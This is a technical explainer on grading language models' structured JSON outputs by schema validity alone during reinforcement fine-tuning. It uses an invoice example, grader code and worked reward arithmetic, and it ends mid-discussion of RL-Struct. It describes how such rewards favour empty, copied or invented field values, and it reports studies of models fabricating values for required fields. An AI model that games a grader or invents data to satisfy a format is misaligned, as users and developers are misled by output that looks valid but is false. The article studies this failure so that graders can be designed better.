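# Schema-only grading of structured outputs and the reward it gives to empty or placeholder values

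## What a schema check tests and what it leaves untested

Schema-only grading scores a language model's structured output by checking only that every field exists and holds the right type of data, such as text or a number. It does not compare the contents with anything. The check takes little compute and is useful for software that only has to read the output without crashing. It becomes a problem when a developer uses the score as the reward in training, because an output full of blanks, defaults or invented values can score as high as a correct one. Some developers and researchers defend a reward for valid structure, usually as one part of a larger score. Others want the grader to compare each field with a known answer, or to test the values in ways that need no known answer.

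### Structured outputs and JSON Schema

A structured output is a model response in a fixed machine-readable form. The usual form is a JSON object, a set of named fields with a value for each, which nearly every programming language can read. Companies use structured outputs to pull data out of documents, to fill in forms and to pass instructions from one program to another. Take a short invoice:

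> Invoice 4471 from Harlow Paper Ltd, 3 March 2026. Subtotal £410.00, VAT £82.00, total £492.00

An accounts system might need eight fields from it. A correct response looks like this:

```json
{
  "vendor": "Harlow Paper Ltd",
  "invoice_number": "4471",
  "invoice_date": "2026-03-03",
  "subtotal": 410.00,
  "tax": 82.00,
  "total": 492.00,
  "currency": "GBP",
  "purchase_order": null
}
```

The last value is `null`, which JSON uses to show that a value is absent. This invoice has no purchase order number, so `null` is correct.

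JSON Schema is a standard language for stating which keys, types, formats and ranges a JSON object must have. A plausible schema for the invoice task, written as it would appear in a Python program, is:

```python
SCHEMA = {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
        "vendor":         {"type": "string"},
        "invoice_number": {"type": "string"},
        "invoice_date":   {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
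        "subtotal":       {"type": "number"},
        "tax":            {"type": "number"},
        "total":          {"type": "number"},
        "currency":       {"enum": ["GBP", "EUR", "USD"]},
        "purchase_order": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    },
    "required": ["vendor", "invoice_number", "invoice_date", "subtotal",
                 "tax", "total", "currency", "purchase_order"],
    "additionalProperties": False,
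}
```

A validator is a program that checks an object against a schema and reports any rules the object breaks. An object that breaks no rules is schema-valid, even if its values are wrong.

Many services can also prevent most schema violations through constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding software works out which tokens could still lead to a schema-valid object, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and samples from what remains. After `"subtotal":`, the schema requires a number, so the software allows digits and blocks letters and quotation marks. The next digit could be a 4, as the start of 410, or a 0. The schema allows both, so the model's probabilities determine which one is sampled. Constrained decoding does not fully guarantee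 even valid structure, because a response can reach its length limit in the middle of an object, and decoders often support only part of the JSON Schema language.

### How reinforcement fine-tuning uses a grader

Fine-tuning means further training an existing model for a particular job. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies correct responses and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the developer instead supplies prompts and a grader, a program or second model that gives each response a numeric reward. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service samples several responses to a prompt, runs the grader on each, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this across the dataset until the data run out or the developer stops the job.

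Amazon's version is much the same. Its cloud business, AWS, offers Bedrock, a service for running and tuning models. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* identifies the algorithm as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to the others sampled for the same prompt.

OpenAI suggests starting reinforcement fine-tuning with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and AWS suggests 100 to 200. OpenAI says the method won't help a model that already scores at the minimum or maximum, and AWS says it may be unnecessary once rewards exceed 95 percent.

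The number from the grader is the model's only feedback on its responses, so anything the developer cares about has to affect that number. OpenAI's *Graders* describes several ways to produce it: exact string comparison, measures of text similarity, scoring by another model, custom Python code, and formulas that combine the results. The Python option requires a function with two arguments, `sample`, which holds the model's output, and `item`, which holds the matching row of the training data, including any reference values (the correct field values for that example). The function returns a number, and if it crashes, the response scores zero. The code has two minutes to run and no network access, so it could not look up Harlow Paper Ltd in a company register. It can use `jsonschema`, a standard Python validator, which is already installed.

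A schema-only grader, one whose score depends only on whether the output is schema-valid, takes a few lines:

```python
import json, jsonschema

def grade(sample, item):
    try:
        invoice = json.loads(sample["output_text"])
        jsonschema.validate(invoice, SCHEMA)
        return 1.0
    except (ValueError, jsonschema.ValidationError):
        return 0.0
```

Schema checks are an ordinary way to grade outputs. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* lists "format validation" among the common tasks for which Amazon provides a guided template.

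### Four outputs with the same score

The function above receives `item` and never uses it. Write *x* for the invoice, *y* for the model's output and *V* for the set of all schema-valid objects. The reward is then

*r*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *y* is in *V*, and 0 otherwise,

and *x* does not appear on the right-hand side. Any single object in *V* therefore earns 1.0 on every invoice in the dataset, including invoices the model has not read. Whether an extraction is correct, by contrast, depends on *x* and *y* together.

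The table shows four responses to the Harlow Paper invoice, all of which pass.

| Field | Correct | Placeholders | Copied input | Plausible filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vendor | Harlow Paper Ltd | (empty string) | (the whole invoice text) | Acme Corp |
| invoice_number | 4471 | (empty string) | (empty string) | INV-001 |
| invoice_date | 2026-03-03 | 1970-01-01 | 1970-01-01 | 2024-01-15 |
| subtotal | 410.00 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
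| tax | 82.00 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| total | 492.00 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| currency | GBP | GBP | GBP | GBP |
| purchase_order | null | null | null | null |
| **Score** | **1.0** | **1.0** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

A placeholder value fills a field without using information from the input. Common placeholders include the empty string, zero, "N/A" and 1 January 1970, the date from which many computer systems count time. A person who opened the placeholder record would see at once that something had gone wrong. The copied-input record contains every fact on the invoice, but all in the wrong field. Plausible filler is an invented value that looks like a real answer but has no basis in the input. It is the hardest of these failures to spot, because Acme Corp could be a supplier, the sums add up, and the tax is 20 percent of the subtotal, as on the real invoice.

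Two fields are also correct in the three faulty records, because the invoice happens to be in pounds and have no purchase order, which matches a fixed guess of GBP and `null`. OpenAI advises that an RFT task should be "guess-proof", because rewarding lucky guesses makes the training signal noisy. This grader rewards even wrong guesses if they fit the schema. Training might move a model towards one passing output over another, depending on how the rewards within a group compare.

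### What each keyword enforces

One natural response is to write a stricter schema. How much this helps depends on the keywords, which are the named rules that make up a schema.

`required` lists the keys that must be present but places no condition on their values, so an empty string satisfies it. `properties` only constrains fields that are present. Without `required`, the invoice schema would therefore accept the empty object `{}`, which has no field of the wrong type and no unexpected field, and the grader would give it a reward of 1.0. If the developer also omits the outer `"type": "object"`, a bare number or a quoted sentence passes too, because the remaining rules apply only to objects. `additionalProperties: False` rejects keys that the schema does not name, which stops a model from adding fields but not from leaving the named ones empty.

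The `type` keyword separates text from numbers, lists, true-or-false values and `null`. It catches a common error, a total returned as the text "£492.00" when the accounts system needs the number 492, but it accepts both 492 and 0. Range keywords help a little. A rule that the total must exceed zero rejects 0 but still accepts 0.01.

The example schema in OpenAI's guide shows how little `type` and `required` check. The task is to answer questions about a company's security policy in two fields, `compliant` and `explanation`. The guide's text limits `compliant` to "yes", "no" or "needs review", but the schema declares both fields only as required strings, so two empty strings would satisfy it. The score in OpenAI's example comes instead from a grader that checks `compliant` against a reference value and has another model assess the explanation.

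`enum` restricts a field to a closed list of values. Of the keywords here, it comes closest to constraining meaning. For `currency`, it rules out "pounds", "£" and the empty string, but a permitted value can still be wrong. If nine out of ten invoices in a dataset are in sterling, a model can guess GBP without reading any of them and usually be right. OpenAI gives a related warning about skewed data, where a model learns to guess a label that appears most of the time. A developer could generate a separate schema for each invoice, with only the correct value in each `enum`. That would work, but it amounts to comparing the output with reference values and needs the same labelled data.

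`minLength` sets the minimum number of characters in a string. Setting it to 1 for `vendor` and `invoice_number` makes the placeholder record fail, but a single space, "-", "N/A" and "Unknown" still pass. This setting excludes only the empty string, which is the easiest placeholder to find in a database afterwards. `maxLength` sets the maximum, and a limit longer than any real supplier's name but shorter than the invoice can keep an entire invoice out of `vendor`.

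The `pattern` keyword tests a string against a regular expression, a notation for describing the format of text. For the date, a developer might write `^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$`, which matches four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens. Without the opening `^` and closing `$`, JSON Schema accepts any string that contains a match, including a full sentence with a date in it. Even with them, 100 million strings fit the pattern. About 3.65 million of those are calendar dates (9999-99-99 is not), and only one is the date on the invoice.

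`format` looks like the proper tool for dates, and it is the keyword most likely to mislead. In the current JSON Schema standard, `"format": "date"` is by default an annotation, a note to whoever reads the schema, and enforcement is optional. The Python `jsonschema` library follows that default. The grader shown above therefore accepts "next Tuesday" as an invoice date and returns 1.0. To turn the check on, the developer has to pass a format checker explicitly:

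```python
jsonschema.validate(invoice, SCHEMA,
                    format_checker=jsonschema.FormatChecker())
```

Coverage is uneven after that. The library checks `date` values against the calendar, but for `email` it looks only for an @ sign. For `date-time` it needs an additional package, and it silently skips the test if the package is missing. The packages that OpenAI lists for its grading environment do not include it. Ajv, a widely used JavaScript validator, has kept its formats in a separate plug-in since version 7, and by default it refuses to load a schema that names a format it does not recognise. Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against class definitions, tests whether a field is a date only if the developer declared it as a date rather than as text. The safest way to find out whether a grader checks dates is to give it a non-date and look at the score. None of these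 checks would catch the placeholder record, because 1 January 1970 is a real date.

With all these rules in force, the schema rejects the empty strings and, with a well-chosen length limit, the copied invoice. The values Acme Corp, INV-001 and 120 still pass. No standard keyword can require that a total equal the subtotal plus the tax. A validator also can't check that a vendor's name appears in the source document, because it receives only the output and the schema. A value-level check tests a field's content beyond its existence and type. A schema can do some of this with `enum` or a numeric range, but the grader needs the invoice or the correct answer to test whether a value is true of this invoice.

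### Where customers can run it

OpenAI is closing its RFT service. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job from starting one. On 2 July it extended the bar to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will end new jobs for everyone else on 6 January 2027. The RFT service supported only o4-mini, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026 together with its fine-tuned versions. By mid-November OpenAI had removed o4-mini from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdown having gone ahead. OpenAI's *Changelog* has no entry for the shutdown up to 5 November, and none since June that opens another model to fine-tuning. It is likely, then, that some customers can still create fine-tuning jobs until January but have no model available for RFT.

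Microsoft sells RFT through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. In mid-2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as available by invitation. Microsoft had expanded o4-mini training to at least 13 cloud regions that April (Microsoft, 2026). Its Python graders take the same two arguments as OpenAI's and run with the same version of `jsonschema`, so the schema-only grader above should work there without changes. Customers who want the JSON response format supply a schema with the job; otherwise, they get plain text.

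Amazon has moved towards open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Bedrock began to support them for RFT in February, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). Customers can grade outputs with rules they write or with an AI judge. By August, AWS listed three models for Bedrock: its own Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Amazon's SageMaker AI service supports more models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists additions ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss-120b. Teams with their own hardware can run the same training loop on open-weight models with open-source libraries, using whatever grader code they choose to write.

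## How a schema-only reward favours empty, default, copied and invented values

The four records for the Harlow Paper invoice all score 1.0, so training on a group that contains only those four favours none of them. A preference can still develop over many invoices. If full extractions occasionally break the schema and placeholder records never do, placeholder records score higher on average, and training makes them more common.

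### From rewards to advantages

GRPO, the algorithm behind Amazon's service, expresses its comparison of responses to the same prompt as a number called the advantage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, a paper on training reasoning models, give the usual formula:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of response *i*, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

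Suppose the model writes eight responses to the Harlow Paper invoice and seven pass. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.331. Each passing response gets (1 − 0.875) / 0.331, about +0.38, and the failure gets (0 − 0.875) / 0.331, about −2.65. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +0.35 and −2.47.

Suppose the failure came from a response that read the invoice correctly but returned the total as the text "£492.00". Wang and colleagues point out that GRPO evaluates the whole response as a single action. So the −2.65 applies to every token in it, including those that spell "Harlow Paper Ltd". A placeholder record in the same group gets +0.38 on every token, as a correct record does.

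Partial credit does not help here. Daily Dose of DS's *Training an LLM to Generate Reliable Structured Output*, a tutorial that trains an invoice extractor on a schema-only reward, gives 0.5 to JSON that parses but breaks the schema. If seven outputs score 1 and one scores 0.5 instead of 0, each score's distance from the mean and the standard deviation both halve, so the advantages stay at +0.38 and −2.65. The 0.5 score changes the advantages only in groups that also contain output that doesn't parse.

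If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts with this result zero-variance prompts. They contribute nothing to the update, so the model can learn from a schema-only grader only when some responses in a group pass and others fail.

### How placeholders gain ground

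Suppose that 95 percent of a model's responses are full extractions and 5 percent are placeholder records. If each of the eight fields in an extraction has a 1 percent chance of a type slip or a cut-off, the extraction passes about 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸). The placeholder record always passes, so the average reward is about 0.92 for full extractions and 1 for placeholder records.

In an idealised multiplicative update with step size 1, training multiplies the probability of each kind of output by *e* raised to the power of its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Each update therefore multiplies the odds of a placeholder record against an extraction by *e*^1 / *e*^0.92 = *e*^0.08, or about 1.083. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and reach 1 to 1 after *n* = ln 19 / 0.08, or about 37 updates. After another 37, placeholders make up 95 percent of the output.

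Over those 74 updates, the average reward rises from 0.924 to 0.996. A developer who watched only the reward would think the model had nearly stopped making mistakes, even though the share of responses that are valid, full extractions would have fallen from 87 percent to under 5 percent.

The figure of 37 depends on several assumptions. The calculation uses exact average rewards, whereas real training uses samples. It also leaves out every penalty, and its step size is arbitrary (a step of 0.1 would take ten times as many updates). Finally, it assumes that the model already produces some placeholders, because training can't reinforce an output the model never samples.

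The most important assumption is that extractions keep failing at the same rate. An update that makes "£492.00" less likely may also teach the model to write 492, as the developer wanted. If the pass rate of extractions rose to 99 percent, the gap would shrink to 0.01 and reaching parity from the same start would take about 294 updates. If extractions stopped failing, the drift would stop. The outcome depends on whether the model learns to correct its extractions faster than it learns to avoid extracting values.

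The algorithm also changes the speed. GRPO enlarges the gap by dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when failures are rare. With very large groups and the same step size, parity would come after about nine updates. With groups of eight, slightly more than half of the groups would contain no failure at the start and would have no effect. A plain gradient step on the log-odds moves slowly while placeholders are rare and would take about 310 updates. OpenAI says only that its service applies "policy-gradient updates", so none of these numbers is a forecast for that service. The direction is the same in all three calculations because it depends only on which kind of output passes more often.

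The size of the gap will vary with the model and the schema. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Apple, tested models on extracting data from images into JSON. Schema validity fell as schemas became more deeply nested. A 4-billion-parameter model lost around 40 percent on the deepest schemas, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 95 percent. This suggests that small models face the strongest pressure to use placeholders when schemas are complicated, although the benchmark did not compare full extractions with placeholder records.

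### A penalty for leaving the original model

Many training setups subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread probability over the same outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best attainable result under such a penalty. If *π*₀(*a*) is the original probability of output *a*, *V*(*a*) is its average reward and *τ* is the strength of the penalty, the optimum is proportional to

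*π*₀(*a*) · *e*^(*V*(*a*)/*τ*)

The odds of a placeholder record therefore rise by a total factor of *e*^(0.08/*τ*) and then stop. With the starting share of 5 percent, the final share depends heavily on *τ*:

| Penalty strength *τ* | Factor on the odds | Final share of placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 10.5% |
| 0.027 | 19 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2,981 | 99.4% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents the formula as a guarantee against mode collapse, in which a model ends up producing only one kind of output. Under the formula, no output that starts with a probability above zero can fall to zero, but a model that returns placeholders 99.4 percent of the time still meets that condition. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, traces the pressure to collapse to the objective of maximising average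 reward, and treats the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

A schema-only grader gives the developer little basis for tuning the penalty, since the pass rate looks good in every row of the table. A strong penalty also discourages all changes, including the one from "£492.00" to 492. Some developers leave the penalty out, and Wang and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments.

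### What constrained decoding changes

If the decoder enforces every rule in the schema, every completed response passes. Extractions and placeholders both have an average reward of 1, so the gap is zero and the odds are multiplied by *e*^0 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. The reward is saturated from the first step. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all samples succeed, only the KL term still affects the model, pulling it towards the original model.

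A model can score almost perfectly on schema validity and still extract data poorly. Feng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on about 1,200 images through OpenAI's structured output interface. The output was valid 99.75 percent of the time, but only 51.9 percent of the fields matched the reference, even counting near matches. With an ordinary prompt, validity fell to 95.2 percent while the field score rose to 56.9 percent, so a reward based only on validity would have favoured the less accurate setting.

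Any drift under constrained decoding has to come from something other than the schema check. One possibility is a token limit, which can cut off a long extraction but leave room for a short placeholder record, so that the two earn different rewards again. An explicit length penalty would also favour the short record. The version of GRPO in *Writing-Zero* (2025) divides each response's contribution by its length, which reinforces each token more strongly in short passing responses. This has no effect when all the advantages are zero, so it can speed up a drift but can't start one.

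When every response passes, the schema score adds the same constant to each reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it. If the developer combines the schema score with another grader, such as an AI judge of clarity, that other grader alone determines the update. A grader crash unrelated to the content can also add noise, since it would give one response an advantage of −2.65 and raise the advantages of the other seven.

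Responses can also fail when the validator checks rules that the decoder doesn't enforce. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the guide to its constrained decoding feature, lists `minLength`, `maxLength`, `pattern`, `format` and numeric ranges as unsupported for fine-tuned models, and a strict schema that contains unsupported rules returns an error. A developer who wants those rules can give the decoder a looser schema and check the rest in the grader. Training pressure then concentrates on the rules left to the grader, because they are the only ones a response can break.

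Some evidence suggests that real systems do not fully enforce the schema. OpenAI describes a small percentage of parsing errors as normal early in reinforcement fine-tuning. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, only 95.0 percent of GPT-5's outputs through the structured output interface were valid. Even rare failures can dominate an update, because some training code skips saturated groups. *Rewarding the Unlikely* describes a method that collects samples with nonzero advantages until it has a full batch. With a schema-only reward, that batch would come entirely from the few invoices on which a sample failed.

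### Required fields and missing information

So far the invoice has contained the answers. When the input lacks them, a required field leaves the model with fewer honest options, even before any training on a schema-only reward. OpenAI requires developers to mark every field as required in Structured Outputs, but they can imitate an optional field by allowing `null` as a second type, as the invoice schema does for `purchase_order`. OpenAI's guide warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can lead to made-up values when the input is unrelated to the schema.

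The guide suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases. This is sensible for a deployed system, but under a schema-only reward the fallback also earns full marks on invoices the model could have read. The instruction makes placeholders more common at the start of training, and the grader doesn't confine them to the cases they were meant for.

In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported giving GPT-5.2 an invoice schema, an empty input and an instruction to leave fields at their defaults, and getting back a filled-in record with invented values. The same test through the API did not reproduce the result, so the case is weak evidence by itself.

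Usman (2026) tested this more systematically in *PhantomFill*, giving 13 models inputs that could not support an answer and varying only the answer format. For example, one question asked what people thought of a social media post, but the input showed only that it had 870 replies, not what they said. In free text, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2 percent of trials. With a JSON schema that offered "insufficient evidence" as a value, it never did. With required fields and no such option, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials.

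Ten of the 13 models fabricated in 100 percent of trials with required fields. That figure overstates the effect of the format, because most of them fabricated almost as often in free text. The nine open-weight models did so in 65 to 100 percent of free-text trials, and six of them in about 95 percent or more. Only GPT-5.5 went from almost never fabricating to always fabricating. The escape value was of limited help, because only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 used it reliably.

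Usman repeated the test with constrained decoding on five open-weight models. The schema allowed "insufficient evidence" for sentiment and `null` for themes and a sample reaction. In 200 trials, the models never used these options for those three fields. They declined to answer 12 times, always on a separate field about how controversial the post was, after inventing values for the rest. Explicitly telling models not to infer sentiment also made no difference for four of the six tested when the fields were required, though he ran only ten trials per model.

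Some models refused to fill in the form. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered in prose in all 40 trials with required fields. In a second test, on support tickets with no call transcript, Opus returned a JSON object of its own design that reported insufficient data. A schema-only grader would give both kinds of response zero. In a group with seven fabricated records and one refusal, the refusal would get an advantage of −2.65. Training would therefore push the model towards inventing an answer.

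That last step is an inference, because *PhantomFill* measured models as released and trained none of them. The paper is also by a single independent researcher and uses synthetic English inputs from two domains. Its results do show that many models already invent values for required fields, a behaviour that a schema-only reward could reinforce.

### Which schema rules favour which form

Under the multiplicative update, the probabilities of two outputs that always pass grow by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Among the contentless outputs that a schema accepts, the most common after training will therefore be the one the original model was already most likely to write.

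A schema-only reward favours omitting any field outside the `required` list, because leaving it out is not penalised and including it risks a type error. If the invoice schema required only two of its eight fields, a record with just those two would pass about 98 percent of the time, against 92 percent for a full one. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset of experiments on cold spray (a process that coats surfaces with metal particles), found omissions in the extractions of a model that had not been trained on such a reward. In some cases the article did not cover the point and the model dropped the field instead of returning an empty value, while in others the model missed information that was there. For this reason *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for structured extraction, distinguishes a missing field from an explicit `null`, whereas a schema that makes the field optional accepts either.

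A model can't omit a required field, so a schema-only reward favours default values. The easiest values that pass are the empty string, 0, `false`, an empty list, and `null` where the schema allows it. They are short, have the right type, and appear in many code examples in a model's training data.

A high `minLength` on a free-text field favours copying from the prompt. If the schema requires a description of at least 200 characters, an empty string fails, and a language model is unlikely to write 200 hash signs unprompted. But almost any long passage from the invoice text in the prompt will pass. Without constrained decoding, a single long line is safer to copy than the whole document, because a raw line break inside a JSON string makes the object invalid. This is reasoning from the scoring rule, and none of the studies above measured copying.

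Enums, patterns and date rules favour plausible filler because they reject blanks and disclaimers, leaving only answers that look real. In Usman's support-ticket test, GPT-5.5 had no transcript to work from and invented a value for the customer's mood, a required enum, in all 20 trials. It never invented a customer quote, because that field was free text and it could write "no quote available". It invented entries for a list with a minimum number of complaints in 3 of 20 trials.

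### What a tighter schema can't remove

A developer who finds placeholders in the output might add rules to the schema until the placeholders fail. But the schema must still accept the correct record for the Harlow Paper invoice, so that record also passes when it is returned for any other invoice.

Simpler fillers usually survive as well. Feng and colleagues wrote a recipe for them, for a legitimate purpose: their prompt tells models how to mark a required field when the image does not show the answer. A string becomes a row of hash signs of the minimum length, or the shortest text that fits the pattern. A number becomes 0 or the lowest permitted value, an enum takes its first option, and a date becomes 1 January 1970. Suppose the invoice schema now requires a vendor of at least three characters, an invoice number of at least four digits, and a subtotal and total of at least 0.01. The recipe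 gives:

```json
{
  "vendor": "###",
  "invoice_number": "0000",
  "invoice_date": "1970-01-01",
  "subtotal": 0.01,
  "tax": 0,
  "total": 0.01,
  "currency": "GBP",
  "purchase_order": null
}
```

A further rule could ban hash signs or dates before 2000, but the recipe would then produce other fillers. Each ban removes the fillers that are easiest to recognise, so those that remain look more like plausible inventions such as "Acme Corp".

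Tightening the schema can slow the drift. Suppose a new rule eliminates the placeholder records that made up 5 percent of the output and leaves plausible filler at 1 percent. With the same gap of 0.08, filler becomes as common as extractions after about 57 updates instead of 37. But stricter rules also give genuine extractions more ways to fail. If their pass rate fell from 92 to 85 percent, the gap would widen to 0.15 and filler would catch up after about 31 updates, sooner than under the loose schema. For example, if a supplier uses invoice numbers like 4471/A, a pattern that accepts only digits will always reject the correct value but accept an invented 1001.

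## The case for rewarding valid structure

An output has to satisfy its schema, even when the schema constrains the values only loosely. If the Harlow Paper record lacks a closing brace, the accounts system can't read any of its eight fields, so even a correct total is useless. Developers who reward valid structure give this as their first reason. They add that a validator takes almost no compute to run and needs no labelled data, and some argue that a model learns structure first and content afterwards.

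### What an invalid record costs

*ExtractBench* gives every field of an invalid record a score of zero, as a strict importer would. Six leading models of early 2026 made 210 attempts to extract data from PDFs, and only 107 produced valid JSON. None of the 42 attempts on company filings with 369 fields produced valid JSON. Excluding those filings, the models got 28.0 percent of fields right across all remaining attempts, but 72.9 percent when the output was valid.

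Some of that gap looks avoidable. Of the 103 failures, 31 were due to trailing commas, which strict parsers reject but a few lines of clean-up code could remove without any training. Fixing the format would not close the whole gap, though, because the valid outputs came mostly from the easier documents.

A structural reward could help more with some schemas and models than with others. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced acceptable JSON more than 84 percent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 percent of the values right. For models like these, wrong values are at least as large a problem as format.

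Schema-only grading saves the work of preparing correct answers for each document. Annotators spent 67.9 hours on this for *ExtractBench*'s 35 documents, including about eight hours on each filing. A developer writes a schema once, and the validator can then apply it to any number of documents.

A grader that compares values also needs output that parses. If only 1 percent of a model's responses parse, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain none that do, and the grader gives all eight responses zero. A pass-or-fail schema check would give the same zeros, so a reward for structure helps in those groups only if it gives partial credit for nearly valid output.

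### Schema Reinforcement Learning

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), a group led from Tsinghua University, built a reward of that kind in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 108,528 schema files from GitHub and a public schema library, then discarded those with dead links or faulty syntax. They called the remaining 40,706 SchemaBench and used 36,960 for training and 3,746 for testing. They chose reinforcement learning partly because they couldn't produce enough valid example records for supervised training on schemas this complex.

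SchemaBench has three generation tasks. In Complex Schema, the model receives a schema and an instruction to "generate a valid JSON object" that follows it, with no document to read. Custom Formats adds a rule in a field's description, such as requiring a strong password or the base64 encoding of the words "penguin dog cat". The grader enforces the rule with `pattern` or with `const`, a keyword that permits exactly one value. Escape Translation supplies a string full of backslashes and quotation marks, and the grader checks that the right field contains it unchanged.

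Custom Formats and Escape Translation make up three quarters of the training prompts. Most of the training therefore checked some values, but only against rules or strings in the prompt.

During training, a validator scores each response by the share of its tokens that satisfy the schema. If a syntax error stops the parser, the validator splits the text at the error and scores the rest separately. A learned reward model adds a second score. The training data include no reference answers about any document, so the reward model has no evident way to learn whether an extracted value is true.

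Partial credit can weaken the pressure towards placeholders. Suppose the correct Harlow Paper extraction with "£492.00" as its total scores 0.9 instead of 0, and the other seven responses pass. Lu and colleagues subtract the average score of the other responses but don't divide by the standard deviation, so this response gets an advantage of −0.1 instead of −1. With GRPO's division, its advantage would be −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.

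The models were two sizes of Meta's Llama, and the gains on SchemaBench were large. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | 8B untuned | 8B supervised | 8B reinforcement | 3B untuned | 3B supervised | 3B reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SchemaBench, average of three tasks | 36.45 | 60.59 | 79.67 | 28.51 | 56.48 | 72.50 |
| Complex Schema only | 64.26 | 74.56 | 90.48 | 49.84 | 71.71 | 82.25 |
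| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 95.91 | 89.46 | 90.90 | 80.97 | 82.94 | 84.23 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.83 | 66.97 | 70.74 | 62.38 | 61.50 | 57.99 |
| BFCL-Live (function calling) | 24.08 | 52.69 | 70.10 | 35.72 | 64.10 | 57.00 |

In a shorter run of 10,000 samples, a plain pass-or-fail check raised the 3B model's score only slightly, from 28.51 to 31.15 percent. Adding the fine-grained validator raised it to 35.59 percent, and adding comments in which the model reasons about the structure as it writes raised it to 44.89 percent.

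The GSM8K and MMLU rows show scores on ordinary questions that the model had to answer in JSON. The 3B model's SchemaBench score rose by 44 points, while its arithmetic score (GSM8K) rose by 3 and its general knowledge score (MMLU) fell by 4. The 8B model's GSM8K and MMLU scores both fell, though by less than they did under supervised tuning.

The last row is the closest to a practical test. It gives scores on BFCL-Live, the part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard built from real users' requests. In function calling, a model writes JSON that names a function and supplies its arguments. Reinforcement learning beat supervised tuning by 17 points at 8B but lost to it by 7 at 3B. Lu and colleagues nevertheless present the 3B score as further proof of their method's superiority, "even in the absence of a ground truth answer". Their own table contradicts the claim of superiority, though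 the remark about ground truth is fair, since the supervised models had also trained on about 50,000 function-calling examples.

The published percentages for the 8B model fit a test of 2,251 questions, including 875 that offer no suitable function and should be declined. Those 875 account for 352 of the 392 additional questions that the model got right after reinforcement, compared with supervised tuning. The untuned model had scored 60 percent on them, largely because it rarely produced a valid call. Supervised tuning cut that to 25 percent, and reinforcement raised it to 66. On the 1,335 questions that require correct calls, the 8B model scored 72.5 percent after reinforcement and 69.1 after supervised tuning. The 3B model scored 63.7 percent after reinforcement and 74.2 after supervised tuning.

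A high SchemaBench score is weak evidence that a model can extract data. In Complex Schema, any schema-valid object is a right answer, so the validator checks everything the task requires. The Harlow Paper placeholder record and the Acme Corp one would both be perfect responses to that schema. Complex Schema and data extraction share some skills, such as following nested rules and escaping quotation marks, and progress on those should carry over. But SchemaBench never requires a model to find the right total among three amounts on an invoice.

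If the training prompts contain no documents, the reward can't teach a model to ignore one. But training then repeatedly rewards the model for making up a value whenever a schema requires one, which is a risk. The tests in the table don't show whether the model would also make up values when given real invoices.

### Syntax before semantics in RL-Struct

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, make the fullest argument that structure comes first. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write recipes as JSON, with a reward made of five terms:

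| Term | What it measures | Weight | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the output parses as JSON | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Structure | Whether every required key is present | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Format | Whether the output sits in a code block labelled as JSON | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Correctness | Overlap with the reference answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length | Penalty for output outside a set range | 0.1 | 0 |

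These formulas allow a maximum of 2.9, although the paper gives 3.2. A well-formed record with no correct content would earn 2.4, or 83 percent of the maximum. The trained model produced valid JSON 92.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.1 percent for a supervised version of the same model. Content accuracy, which combines word overlap with a rating by GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 80.0 to 84.5 percent.

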